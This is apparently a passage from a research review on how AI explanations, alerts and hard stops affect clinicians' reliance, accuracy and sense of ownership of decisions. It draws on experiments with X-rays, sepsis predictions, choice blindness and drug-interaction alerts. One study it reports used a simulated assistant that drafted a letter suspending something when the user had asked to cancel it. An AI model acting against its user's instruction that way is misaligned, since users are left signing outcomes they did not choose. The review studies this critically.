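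*AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an article by the technology company Okoone about the 2026 version, reports that screeners agreed with GPT-4 54% of the time when they worked without it and about 75% of the time when they saw its verdict, with or without a rationale. The verdict alone therefore accounted for most of the influence, as it did with the medical students. The rationale mainly affected which verdicts people followed.

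In this experiment, a rejection counted as wrong if a panel of four experts disagreed with it. Nobody knows which projects would have succeeded, so the results are weaker evidence about accuracy than results from exam questions with known answers.

### Clinicians with X-rays and sepsis predictions

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, asked 222 physicians to diagnose eight chest X-rays with the help of written advice. Some of the X-rays also had marks that explained the advice by showing where the problem was. The marks improved accuracy by 5.7% among physicians in internal and emergency medicine and by 3.4% among radiologists. Only the first result was statistically significant, but the two are close enough that radiologists may have benefited just as much. The marks had little effect on how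 confident either group felt.

All the advice in this experiment was correct, so a physician who copied it without looking at the X-rays would have got every case right. The experiment therefore could not detect overreliance, and an explanation that made physicians follow advice blindly would have appeared to help them.

Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues included wrong advice in an experiment published in *Radiology* in 2024. According to Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024), 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, read eight chest X-rays with a simulated AI. The AI explained its diagnosis with either a box around the suspicious area or similar images from earlier cases.

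| Explanation | Physicians' accuracy, AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Box on the X-ray | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| Similar past cases | 85.3% | 26.1% |

Physicians did considerably better with a box than with the other kind of explanation when the AI was right, and slightly worse when it was wrong. They also decided faster with a box, whether or not the advice was correct. A box makes it easy to check that the X-ray has a cloudy area in that place, but not that the cause is pneumonia. Physicians may have confirmed the cloudy area and then accepted the diagnosis without checking it. The published summary gives no results for advice without an explanation, so we can't tell whether either kind of explanation was better than none.

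*Comparing Explanatory and Exploratory Explainable User Interfaces for AI-Supported Clinical Decision-Making* (Fredriksdotter, Kuratomi Hernandez and Quintero, 2026) tested whether clinicians do better if they can explore a model themselves. Seventeen clinicians, including six physicians, used two displays for predicting sepsis. One showed a fixed summary of feature weights with a short clinical interpretation, and the other let them explore the model interactively. Each clinician judged three patients with each display, and the model was wrong about one of the three.

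Accuracy was 72.5% with the fixed summary and 74.5% with the interactive display, but the uncertainty range for the difference extends from about 16 points in one direction to 18 in the other. Clinicians found the fixed summary easier and quicker to use. They resisted the wrong prediction in 65% of cases with the fixed summary, compared with 47% with the interactive display.

That gap came entirely from clinicians with less experience of intensive care. Half of them resisted the wrong prediction with the fixed summary, but only a fifth did so with the interactive display. Among those with intensive care experience, 86% resisted it with either display. The overall gap amounts to only three people in a group of 17, so the result supports running a larger study but not choosing one display over the other.

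To find out whether explanations cause overreliance, an experiment needs some wrong advice and a comparison group that sees the same advice without explanations.

| Experiment | Participants | Advice without an explanation | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khanna and colleagues | Medical students | Yes | Yes |
| Lane and colleagues | Experts and community screeners | Yes | Yes, in the view of four experts |
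| Gaube and colleagues | Physicians | Yes | No |
| Prinster and colleagues | Physicians | Not reported | Yes |
| Fredriksdotter and colleagues | Clinicians | No | Yes |

None of the three experiments with qualified clinicians is known to meet both requirements. The skin disease experiment by Xu and colleagues met both, but its physicians were right so rarely on their own that wrong advice could hardly lower their accuracy.

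### The task, the explanation and the reader

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* provides the clearest example of explanations helping people catch errors. Participants answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

| Support | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
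| With probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| With experts' explanations | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With the language model's explanations | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

These figures imply that the AI was right on 60% of the questions, so people who read its explanations did better than the AI. That is rare in the experiments on algorithmic advice. It may have happened because a logic question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of an argument against the text and notice where it fails. The student reading about atorvastatin, by contrast, needed medical knowledge of her own.

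Even so, people who read these explanations got more than half of the questions wrong when the AI was wrong. The benefit also did not carry over to another task in the same study, where people corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors when they saw explanations and 37.5% when they saw probabilities, according to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026). The differences between the kinds of support on that task were not quite statistically significant. The researchers dropped their paper's original title, "The Persuasion Paradox", and concluded that no single kind of support works for every task.

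The quality of an explanation also matters, but quality can mean either how clear the explanation is or how well it helps readers find errors. On the logic questions, the language model's explanations worked better than the experts', and readers also rated them as clearer. Clear writing is useful when it lets readers check the steps of an argument. In the drug experiment, it may only have made wrong advice more believable. Designers therefore cannot learn whether an explanation helps users find errors by asking whether they like it.

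Skill alone may not protect people from a persuasive explanation. Khanna and colleagues grouped their students by how often their first answers were right and how sure they were of them. Less skilled students who were very sure benefited most from explanations, gaining 14.9 points when the AI was right and losing 3.7 when it was wrong. Skilled students who were unsure gained only 3.6 points and lost 12.4. They had more right answers to lose and may have lacked the confidence to keep them. These groups were small, and the analysis was exploratory.

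Khanna and colleagues propose giving explanations only to less skilled physicians, which they estimate would raise accuracy by 4.7 points, compared with 3.3 points if everyone received them. But the 4.7 points seem to apply only to the half of the group who would see explanations. The average gain across all physicians would then be about 2.4 points, so on these figures it would be better to give everyone explanations.

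## Explanations that professionals adopt as their own reasons

Professionals often have to give reasons for a decision in a note, report or letter, and an AI's explanation supplies reasons they can paste in. A professional may later remember these as the grounds for her decision, even if she never weighed them. This is plausible because experiments show that people can sincerely defend choices they did not make. But no study seems to have shown it in professionals who use AI. Researchers have instead measured how explanations affect ratings of ownership, control and responsibility, mostly among students and lay people, and have found small or mixed effects.

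### From the screen to the discharge note

Suppose the man with pneumonia has improved, and his physician is considering sending him home. A model estimates a 4% risk that he will be back in hospital within 30 days and recommends discharge. The software adds a rationale: he has had no fever for 48 hours, his oxygen level is normal without support, and his white cell count is falling. The physician could come to adopt these reasons in four steps:

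1. The hospital requires her to record why she is discharging him.
2. The software offers the rationale, with a button that copies it into the discharge note.
3. She agrees with the recommendation, sees nothing false in the text and clicks the button.
4. Two weeks later the man returns with a high fever, and a colleague asks why she sent him home. She rereads her note and answers that his fever had gone, his oxygen was normal and his white cell count was falling.

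Her answer describes the patient correctly, but it may be wrong about how she reached her decision. She may have made up her mind that morning, when she saw him climb the stairs without getting breathless, or the 4% alone may have persuaded her. The note would read the same in either case, or if she had weighed all three findings carefully, so a reviewer can't tell from it whose reasoning it records. The note may also omit something she knew that wasn't in the model's data, such as that the man lives alone and forgets his tablets.

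Professionals often adopt other people's reasons. A junior doctor who hears a consultant's argument, checks it and agrees with it can fully own the resulting decision. Ownership is in doubt only when a doctor records reasons she has not weighed. Other people will then think she did more of the reasoning than she did, and she may eventually believe this herself.

### Sincere reasons that cannot be the real ones

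Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. When asked why they did something, people look for a plausible cause and report that. They are right only when the real cause happens to be noticeable and plausible.

Their best-known example is a study in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one (Wu, 2026, *Aligning to Illusions*). None mentioned its position, and they gave reasons based on differences that did not exist. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that people who cite this study against introspection are mistaken about what introspection is supposed to report. A shopper might be right about what she was thinking as she chose without knowing that the position of the stockings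 had affected her.

Nisbett and Wilson's theory predicts that the physician will give clinical reasons when her colleague asks, because those are plausible causes of a discharge. She is less likely to mention that the button was convenient or that the risk appeared in green. The oncologists who estimated life expectancy with an algorithm's help fit this pattern, naming a fact about the patient as their main reason about four times in five. But the theory does not predict that the physician will forget where her reasons came from.

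An experiment by Bem and McConnell, which Nisbett and Wilson describe, comes closer to that last step. Participants wrote essays against their own opinions, and those who believed they had freely chosen to do so moved towards the view they had defended. When the researchers asked what they had thought a week earlier, they said they had held their new opinion all along. A physician persuaded by an AI's argument might similarly remember having always agreed with its conclusion.

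People can also fail to notice that someone has replaced their choice. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at once in 46 of 354 trials (13%), and in no more than 26% by the most generous count. Johansson and colleagues called this failure to notice *choice blindness*.

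Participants explained the swapped choices with as much detail, emotion and certainty as their real ones. Some cited features that only the rejected face had, so these could not have been their original reasons. Others described the face they had actually chosen, which suggests they still remembered something of it.

In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) found the same effect with jam and tea. Participants noticed no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

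Wu extended the method to AI-written text. Fifty online participants chose the better of two AI responses. Four times each, the responses were swapped, so that participants had to justify their choice while looking at the response they had rejected. They reported only 9% of the swaps. One participant had chosen an answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other answer as "specific and accurate" because of a detail that appeared only there. But some participants who had not objected to any swap described the trick afterwards, so failing to object doesn't always mean that a participant was fooled.

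These experiments show that people can sincerely defend a decision with reasons that did not lead to it. They are less informative about a physician's decision to discharge a patient, which, unlike a choice between two faces, requires expertise, has consequences and can be checked against the patient's chart. Participants also made up reasons for a choice that experimenters had swapped, whereas an AI openly supplies the reasons and does not change the choice.

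In an experiment reported in *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026), participants instructed an AI assistant to cancel something, but for one group of 60 the assistant wrote a letter that only suspended it. Forty-five of them sent the letter. Afterwards, 34 of the 45 said they intended suspension. They may have mistaken the AI's decision for their own, or they may have found suspension a better idea. The other 11 still said they intended cancellation, even though they had put their names to a letter that only suspended it.

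### Whether explanations raise or lower ownership

Explanations could increase ownership, because a physician who understands the reasons for a recommendation can decide whether she agrees with them. But they could also reduce it by making it obvious that the AI has already done the reasoning and left her to approve the result.

In *The Transparency Paradox*, Margondai, Willox and colleagues (2026) tested these predictions on 557 American undergraduates, mostly business students. Participants read about decisions such as hiring someone or choosing a supplier, each with an AI's recommendation. Half saw a brief statement and half saw six to eight bullet points of reasons. All participants then rated seven statements, including "I would feel this decision is MY decision" and others about control, responsibility and authority.

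The average rating was 3.73 out of 5 with detailed reasons and 3.84 without, a difference of 0.19 standard deviations. This weakly supports the second prediction. Participants evaluated ten scenarios, but the paper gives results for six, and the difference was statistically significant in only two. When participants rated working with AI in general at the end, the groups did not differ significantly in how responsible or autonomous they felt.

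Detailed reasons went with slightly higher ownership among students who scored high on openness to experience, a personality trait linked to curiosity, and with lower ownership among the rest. This might mean that curious people examine the reasons and adopt them as their own. But Margondai and colleagues compared many subgroups, so the pattern needs to be replicated.

It is also unclear whether the reasons themselves lowered ownership. Eight bullet points take longer to read than one sentence, and a long list may make a recommendation feel more official whatever it contains. Participants rated how they would feel, so the ratings are partly predictions, and a manager who has to defend a real hiring decision might be glad to have the reasons.

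*Aligning Minds and Machines*, a 2026 preprint on an experiment with simulated self-driving cars, suggests the opposite. It compared several kinds of explanation, including *proximal* explanations, which concern the immediate action (the car is braking because the one in front has slowed), and *distal* explanations, which concern the larger goal (reaching the destination sooner). Participants felt less in control when the AI was driving, and explanations restored some of their sense of control, especially when they combined both levels. Explanations helped less when participants had stated what they wanted to do and the outcome was different.

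The two results may differ because the participants began with different amounts of control. The business students were making the decision themselves, and the AI's reasons replaced some of their own thinking. The drivers had already given up some control, so an explanation could only help them follow what was happening. If so, explanations would do more for ownership in highly automated work than in work where professionals still make the judgment themselves. No experiment has directly compared the two kinds of work.

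The driving experiment measured participants' sense of agency through ratings of control and estimates of short time intervals, but it did not measure whether they had their own reasons for what the car did.

### Responsibility and wrong advice in a pricing task

Matschak and colleagues' experiment is the most detailed attempt to connect explanations, responsibility and reliance. In March 2025, 200 online participants judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000, and could change their answers after seeing an AI's advice. For 102 participants, the advice came with feature weights showing how the car's characteristics had affected the AI's estimate. The researchers altered some of the data so that the AI was right only half the time, and participants never learned which answers were correct.

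Afterwards, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI was and how responsible it was for the outcome. On average, they had abandoned a right answer for wrong advice 1.0 times in 12 and corrected a wrong answer 0.6 times, so the advice made their answers slightly less accurate overall.

Matschak and colleagues then fitted a mediation model, which splits the relationship between two variables into a direct part and parts that run through other variables. The table shows the model's estimates for wrong switches, in which a participant gave up a right answer.

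| Path | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Having explanations → seeing the AI as transparent | 0.192 |
| Transparency → trust in the AI's competence | 0.796 |
| Transparency → responsibility given to the AI | 0.664 |
| Trust → wrong switches | 0.265 |
| Responsibility given to the AI → wrong switches | 0.327 |
| Transparency → wrong switches, directly | −0.255 |

All six are statistically significant, though the direct effect only just is (P = 0.045). Multiplying the coefficients along a path gives the size of the indirect effect. It is 0.796 × 0.265 = 0.211 through trust and 0.664 × 0.327 = 0.217 through responsibility. Adding the direct effect gives the total:

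−0.255 + 0.211 + 0.217 = 0.173

Transparency therefore seems to directly help people resist wrong advice, but it also seems to make them trust the AI more and give it more of the responsibility, which outweighs the benefit.

The data do not fully support this interpretation. The researchers randomly assigned only the explanations. The table's rows after the first are correlations between things participants did or said, and people who rate an AI as transparent may differ from others in many ways. Showing explanations had a correlation of only 0.10 with responsibility given to the AI and about the same with wrong switches. In a sample of 200, either correlation could easily be due to chance. The experiment found that people who rated the AI as more transparent also gave it more responsibility, but it did not establish that showing explanations moves responsibility to the AI.

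Causation could also run the other way. One of the responsibility items, which participants answered after the task, was "I feel that this outcome is largely due to the AI's estimation". A participant who had switched to the AI's answer five times would have good reason to agree because the statement was true, so her switching may have raised her rating. The researchers tested some alternative models, but these concerned how trust and responsibility affect each other.

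The evidence that transparency directly reduces wrong switches is also fragile. Participants who rated the AI as more transparent made slightly more wrong switches (a correlation of 0.14). The relationship becomes negative only in a model that controls for how much trust and responsibility participants gave the AI. This is hard to do reliably here because the three ratings rose and fell together.

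In the study, people who saw the AI as transparent followed it more whether its advice was right or wrong, with almost identical total effects on right switches (0.174) and wrong ones (0.173). The study therefore does not show that transparency favours bad advice over good, though the researchers emphasise that they could trace the increase through trust and responsibility only for wrong switches. Several experiments on explanations and accuracy found a similar increase in following both right and wrong advice.

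The responsibility ratings measure how much responsibility participants assigned to the AI, but participants may not have taken the same amount from themselves. The ratings are also poor evidence that people mistake an AI's reasons for their own, because someone who did would presumably think she had worked out the answer herself and give the AI less credit. If anything, participants who credited the AI with the outcome had noticed its contribution.

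### When the verdict fits but the reasons do not

A professional can agree with a recommendation but reject the reasons for it. The physician might think the man is well enough to go home, while the software recommends discharge because the ward needs his bed. If she copies that explanation into her discharge note, the note will support her decision with a reason she doesn't accept.

Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, separated verdicts from reasons in a study of everyday dilemmas. The researchers first measured the values of 121 British and American participants with a questionnaire, then showed them advice from three chatbots. For someone who cares more about other people than about achievement, the advice on whether to attend a friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation would be:

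| Advisor | Verdict | Reason | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the reasons only | Stay home | You can be a better friend if you don't overextend yourself | 40% |
| Matches both | Go to the party | Being there shows that you care | 31% |
| Matches the verdict only | Go to the party | Keeping your word improves your reputation | 29% |

The last column shows which advisor participants would want to ask about a similar dilemma. The most popular advisor argued from participants' own values to the opposite conclusion. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want advice to offer them an alternative, as long as it starts from what they care about.

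The comparison between the other two advisors is more relevant to why professionals adopt an explanation as their own. Both advisors gave the same verdict, and participants chose them about equally often, even though one argued from a value that participants ranked lower. People may pay less attention to the reasons when they already like the conclusion. If so, professionals who agree with a recommendation could be the most likely to copy a rationale they would reject if they read it closely. This is speculative, because the study did not measure how carefully participants read the advice or whether they later repeated it.

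When participants considered using the advisors for new tasks, the advisor that matched only the reasons lost its lead, and no advisor was clearly the favourite. Participants wanted no advisor in 12% of choices when it would only be consulted, 27% when it would draft a message and 38% when it would act for them. They seemed to want more than shared values before handing over a decision. All of these choices were hypothetical, and the questionnaire measured participants' general values, not what they would have done in each dilemma.

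### How to detect a borrowed reason

A study could test directly whether professionals come to remember an AI's reasons as their own. Physicians would first write down their reasons for a decision, then see the AI's recommendation with or without a rationale. The rationale would include a true but minor detail that physicians rarely mention unprompted, such as a slightly low sodium level. Weeks later, researchers would ask the physicians why they had made the decision and where each reason came from.

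If physicians who had seen the rationale often mentioned the sodium level in their notes, that would show only that they had copied it from the rationale. It would be more interesting if they remembered noticing it themselves when their first list of reasons did not include it. Wu used a similar method to trace participants' justifications to the text they had chosen or rejected. Another group should receive the same rationale from a colleague, because people may forget where they heard a good argument whether it came from a machine or a person.

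### Designs that leave the reasoning to the professional

Several designs are meant to prevent the problem by giving professionals something to reason about instead of a finished argument. The table shows how far researchers have tested them.

| Design | What the professional sees or does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Judicial protocol | Competing arguments for two diagnoses | A small study of accuracy and confidence; a study of ownership was under way in 2025 |
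| Evaluative AI | Evidence for and against each option, with no verdict | A 2023 proposal, with little evidence on ownership |
| Reasons first | Her own reasons, written before the AI's explanation appears | No test of ownership seems to exist |
| Justified acceptance | Her own justification for adopting the advice | A recommendation that its proposers have not tested |

In a *judicial protocol*, the clinician is given the case for each of two diagnoses and decides between them, like a judge. One system can present both cases, or two systems can present opposing ones. Fregosi's *How to Explain in XAI?* reports an early study in which eight spine surgeons and eight radiologists looked for fractures in 18 spinal X-rays. For each X-ray, they recorded a diagnosis, then saw two marked-up versions of the image, one showing evidence for a fracture and the other evidence against, and could then change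 their answer.

The doctors were no less accurate after seeing the two arguments, and the more experienced doctors became more accurate. Confidence rose more in complex cases. But the study did not compare the arguments with an ordinary recommendation or with simply looking at the X-ray again, so a second look may explain some of the improvement. It also did not measure whether the doctors felt the diagnoses were their own.

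To find out, Fregosi and colleagues designed a larger study in which clinicians and medical students diagnose five written cases with a single recommendation and five with a judicial protocol. After each set, they complete the 22-item questionnaire on influence, ownership and responsibility. The researchers were still collecting data in 2025. Fregosi expects the judicial protocol to strengthen ownership but the single recommendation to produce more accurate diagnoses. If both predictions hold, hospitals might have to choose between ownership and accuracy. Everyone uses the single recommendation first, which will make it hard to separate the effect of the design from that of practice.

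Judicial protocols could also worsen the reasons that professionals borrow. Each system has to defend its side even if that side is wrong, so its arguments are meant to persuade and need not be factual. A clinician who compares the reasons the two systems wrote and picks the right diagnosis could still copy a bad argument for it into her report.

In 2023, Miller proposed *evaluative AI*, in which systems help people test their own hypotheses instead of recommending an answer. The physician might enter "safe to go home", and the system would list the patient's normal oxygen level in favour and his fast heart rate against. She would have to decide how much each finding matters, so the conclusion would depend more on her own judgment. The system would still select the evidence, and she could overlook anything it left out. Fregosi and colleagues point out that researchers rarely check whether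 people using such designs still feel that the decision is theirs. They usually measure trust, reliance or satisfaction instead.

In the judgment-first workflow, professionals record only an answer before seeing the AI's advice. A stricter version has them write down their reasons as well. If the physician has written "climbs stairs without breathlessness, wants to go home", her note will contain at least some reasons that can't have come from the AI. She could add the AI's reasons later, and the software could mark which ones she wrote first. Writing reasons first would take time in every case, and it could make her more attached to her first answer.

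Matschak and colleagues recommend that people record their own judgment before seeing an explanation, and that they justify any later change of mind in favour of the AI. Requiring a justification could backfire, because the quickest one for a physician to give is the AI's own rationale, which is already on her screen. A hospital that wants her own reasons would need to hide the rationale while she writes, or ask for information that the rationale doesn't contain.

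## Interruptive alerts, hard stops and passive displays

A hospital can put a warning in a corner of the screen or use it to block an order. In trials with clinicians, pop-ups have usually changed behaviour more than passive displays, and a near-total block changed it a great deal. But patients have not reliably done better, and some have waited longer for treatment they needed. None of these trials measured whether clinicians felt that their decisions were their own. The closest evidence comes from an experiment in which members of the public oversaw a simulated drone and felt less responsible only when they had no choice left.

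### Four ways to warn about a drug order

Suppose a patient takes warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and his physician orders the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for an infection. The combination makes bleeding much more likely. The hospital's software could warn the physician in four ways.

| Design | What happens when she places the order | What she must do to go ahead |
|---|---|---|
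| Passive display | A warning icon appears in the patient's summary | Nothing |
| Dismissible pop-up | A window covers the order | Close the window |
| Pop-up that demands a reason | The window stays until she enters a reason | Pick or type a reason |
| Hard stop | The software rejects the order | Change the order or meet a stated condition |

If a warning about an antibiotic appears in a passive display, a doctor can prescribe the drug without seeing the warning. A pop-up interrupts her, but she can close it with one click, perhaps before reading it. If she must enter a reason to override the warning, she might write "will monitor clotting", and a pharmacist could later check whether she did.

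In all three cases, she can still give the antibiotic if she thinks it is the best choice. With a hard stop, however good her reasons are, she has to stop the warfarin, choose another antibiotic or follow the hospital's process for an exception, such as calling the pharmacy. The hospital has mostly made this decision before she meets the patient.

Researchers don't all use "hard stop" in this sense. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, a literature review, uses it for alerts that block an order unless the clinician takes a significant step, such as consulting a pharmacist. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* uses it for any alert that prescribers must respond to before continuing, which would include a pop-up that demands a reason. The North Carolina study also describes pre-filled orders, typically for three, five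 or seven days of opioids, which steer prescribers without interrupting them.

Many drug alerts apply a fixed rule, such as "never prescribe these two drugs together", rather than a statistical model. They are still useful evidence about interruption because researchers have tested them on clinicians treating real patients.

### Why most dismissals are correct

*Alert fatigue* is the tendency to ignore alerts, including important ones, because there are so many of them. Clinicians are often right to dismiss most of their alerts for a rare condition, even though doing so may seem careless.

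Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have sepsis. An alert has 80% sensitivity, so it fires for 16 of them. It also has a 10% false-alarm rate, so it fires for 98 of the 980 patients who don't have sepsis.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| No alert | 4 | 882 | 886 |

Only 14% of the alerts are correct (16 / 114). A physician who dismissed all of them without reading them would be right 86% of the time, but would also dismiss the alerts for 16 patients with sepsis. In an intensive care unit where 200 of 1,000 patients had sepsis, the same alert would fire 240 times and be correct 160 times (two thirds), so an alert that works well there can be a nuisance on an ordinary ward.

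The example also shows why the share of alerts that clinicians override is a poor measure of alert fatigue. *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me* (Van Cauwenberge, Van Biesen and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which clinicians ignored 49% to 96% of interruptive drug alerts. For the sepsis alert, an override rate of 86% could mean that the physician had dismissed every false alarm and nothing else. At 96%, she would accept only about five alerts, so she would dismiss at least 11 of the 16 correct ones. A hospital has to check which alerts its staff dismiss to tell whether the overrides reflect good judgment or fatigue.

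Alerts also take time. Khan and Schnipper (2026), in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, cite a large academic health system where interruptive alerts for hospital inpatients fired 53,106 times a month and took up about 71 hours of staff time. That is an average of less than five seconds per alert, which leaves little time to reconsider a prescription. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026), repeated false alarms can lead clinicians to override alerts out of habit and miss those that could prevent harm.

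At a Boston hospital, Khan and Schnipper interviewed 15 clinicians who receive alerts and seven people who help design or manage them. The managers knew there were too many alerts, but the hospital retired no more than two a month out of thousands. Its safety leaders worried more about an alert that failed to fire than about one that fired needlessly. One manager called an alert "really good" if clinicians accept it 20% of the time. In the sepsis example, clinicians could accept every correct alert with an acceptance rate below 20%.

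### Pop-ups and passive displays with the same advice

*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) compared a pop-up with a passive display in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. A statistical model estimated each patient's risk of attempting suicide within 30 days. In the 596 visits where the estimated risk was at least 2%, about 8% of all visits, the software randomly showed the clinician either a pop-up suggesting an assessment or a line in the patient's summary that read "elevated suicide risk score". Hovering over the line opened the same pop-up.

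| Result | Pop-up | Passive display |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician chose to assess the patient's risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Assessment documented after that choice | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

The pop-up clearly led to more assessments. But when clinicians chose to assess the patient in response to it, they documented an assessment only about half the time (63 of 121), compared with 11 of 12 times for the passive display. Some may have assessed the patient without recording it, and others may have chosen that option just to close the window. The few who opened the passive warning had gone looking for it, so they were probably more committed to acting on it.

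A year earlier, when the same clinics had no display, clinicians documented assessments for 8% of similar patients, so the passive display did no better than no display and possibly did worse. Each clinician could see either display, depending on the visit, and may have come to expect a pop-up whenever there was something to worry about.

The trial doesn't show that the extra assessments helped anyone. The average estimated risk of a suicide attempt within 30 days was a little over 3%, which implies about 19 attempts among the 561 patients, but the researchers found none in either group. Either the model greatly overestimated the risk in these clinics or the records missed some attempts. The assessments can't explain the gap, because most of the patients had no documented assessment.

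Interrupting clinicians doesn't always change what they do. Physician's Weekly reports a trial in which cardiologists saw prompts to prescribe statins, which lower cholesterol. Neither a passive prompt nor one they had to answer significantly changed their prescribing overall, though the latter slightly increased prescribing at the optimal dose in some patients. Cardiologists think about statins every day and may have already made up their minds, whereas a neurologist treating a tremor may not have considered suicide risk. If so, pop-ups help mainly when they bring up something the clinician has overlooked.

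*Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* also found that clinicians responded much more to interruptive alerts than to passive ones. Postponing an alert saved them no time, partly because it came back later.

*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025) reviewed 69 studies, nearly all of which reported better prescribing. Most of the alerts were interruptive, and none of the studies of passive alerts was a randomised trial, so the evidence on passive displays is less reliable. The review also describes an alert meant to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics after heart surgery. Surgical infections rose after it was introduced. Clinicians who follow an alert may still harm patients if its advice is wrong.

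### Kidney alerts and deaths in two hospitals

*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tested a dismissible pop-up in a trial of 6,030 patients in six American hospitals. Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function that causes no obvious symptoms, so doctors often miss it. For half of the patients, chosen at random, the pop-up appeared whenever a clinician who could write orders opened their record. It offered a link to suggested tests but no advice tailored to the patient. Clinicians could agree or disagree with the diagnosis, and either answer stopped the alert for 48 hours.

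The alerts changed care slightly. For example, clinicians ordered intravenous fluids within a day for 38.4% of patients in the alert group, compared with 34.8% of the others. But about 21% of patients in each group got worse, needed dialysis or died within 14 days.

The results differed between hospitals. In the two non-teaching hospitals, 59 of 379 patients in the alert group died (15.6%), compared with 33 of 386 in the other group (8.6%). After adjustment for differences between patients, the risk of death was still 1.58 times as high with alerts (95% interval, 1.08 to 2.31).

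This could be due to chance. Wilson and colleagues had planned to compare the six hospitals, but they grouped them into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results. In the teaching hospitals, slightly fewer patients died with alerts than without, and across all six hospitals the death rate was 8.9% both with and without alerts. But there is some reason to take the deaths seriously, because the death rate in the non-teaching hospitals' group without alerts was not unusually low. Two years before the trial, the rate among patients with kidney injury in those hospitals was also 8.6%.

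Wilson and colleagues found that extra fluids, the type of clinician who saw the alert and the number of other alerts did not explain the deaths, and they identified no other cause. They suggest that alerts may distract clinicians from more important care, or lead them to do something unnecessary for fear of legal trouble if they don't act. That fear would have some basis, since mock jurors judged radiologists more harshly for missing a brain bleed when an AI had found it.

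A more specific alert may work better. MDedge's *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* (2022) reports a later trial, also presented by Wilson, of more than 5,000 patients with kidney injuries who were taking drugs that could worsen those injuries. With alerts, clinicians stopped more of these drugs, and patients in one subgroup did better. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies covering 41,837 patients. Alerts were associated with less worsening of kidney injury but not with fewer deaths.

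### A near-hard stop that delayed treatment

*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes the trial at two Philadelphia hospitals that used the warning about warfarin and the antibiotic. The researchers randomly assigned 1,971 clinicians, nearly all resident physicians, to two groups. In one group, the software blocked any order that would combine the two drugs and displayed an alert describing the combination as "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need". In the other, pharmacists phoned the clinician, as they had always done.

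It was a *near*-hard stop because clinicians could get past it by calling the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was to prevent Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly affects people with weak immune systems.

The researchers counted a case as a success if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 57% of the 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of the 148 cases in the other group that would have triggered an alert. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then steadily declined.

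The block also delayed treatment for four of the 52 patients involved in the alerts. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not get it preventively. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. The hospital's ethics board ended the trial after about six of its planned seven months. At the start, the board had been so confident in the alert that it questioned whether withholding it from the other group was ethical.

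Strom and Schinnar report that the patients' records showed no infection or blood clot that the delays could have caused. They don't know how many bleeds the alert prevented, so the trial can't show whether the alert did more good than harm. But the trial does show that the success rate alone would have been misleading, because a clinician who gave up on an antibiotic her patient urgently needed would have counted as a success.

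In 2018, Powers and colleagues reviewed the research on hard stops. According to TechTarget, they concluded that hard stops have an important role but that hospitals should carefully assess possible harms and involve users in the design. Users accepted hard stops well in two of the studies, in one case probably because the alerts were infrequent.

### What clinicians enter when they must give a reason

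Requiring clinicians to give a reason for overriding an alert is meant to make them think again while leaving the decision to them. It also creates a record that a hospital can use to learn when its alerts are wrong. But it only works if the reasons are true, and a physician in a hurry may pick whichever is first on the list.

*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) examined an alert that recommended blood pressure drugs for primary care patients with chronic kidney disease. Physicians overrode it more than half the time. The most common reasons they gave were plans to repeat the blood pressure measurement, review the patient's chart or discuss the drug with the patient. According to the paper, this suggests that they had read and understood the recommendation and had good reasons to wait.

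That may be right, since a single high reading often doesn't justify a new drug. But all three reasons are promises about the future, and a physician might also choose one just to close the window. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by checking how many of the physicians who promised to repeat the measurement did so.

Physicians can also accept an alert without much thought. The alert included a drug order with the box already ticked, and physicians who accepted the alert signed the order only about a third of the time. The paper suggests that most of the others changed their minds. In a few cases, a physician later cancelled a signed order as an error. One patient wrote to ask about losartan, a drug on her list that she had never taken. Her physician replied that there may have been a misunderstanding and wrote, "I ordered it at your last visit".

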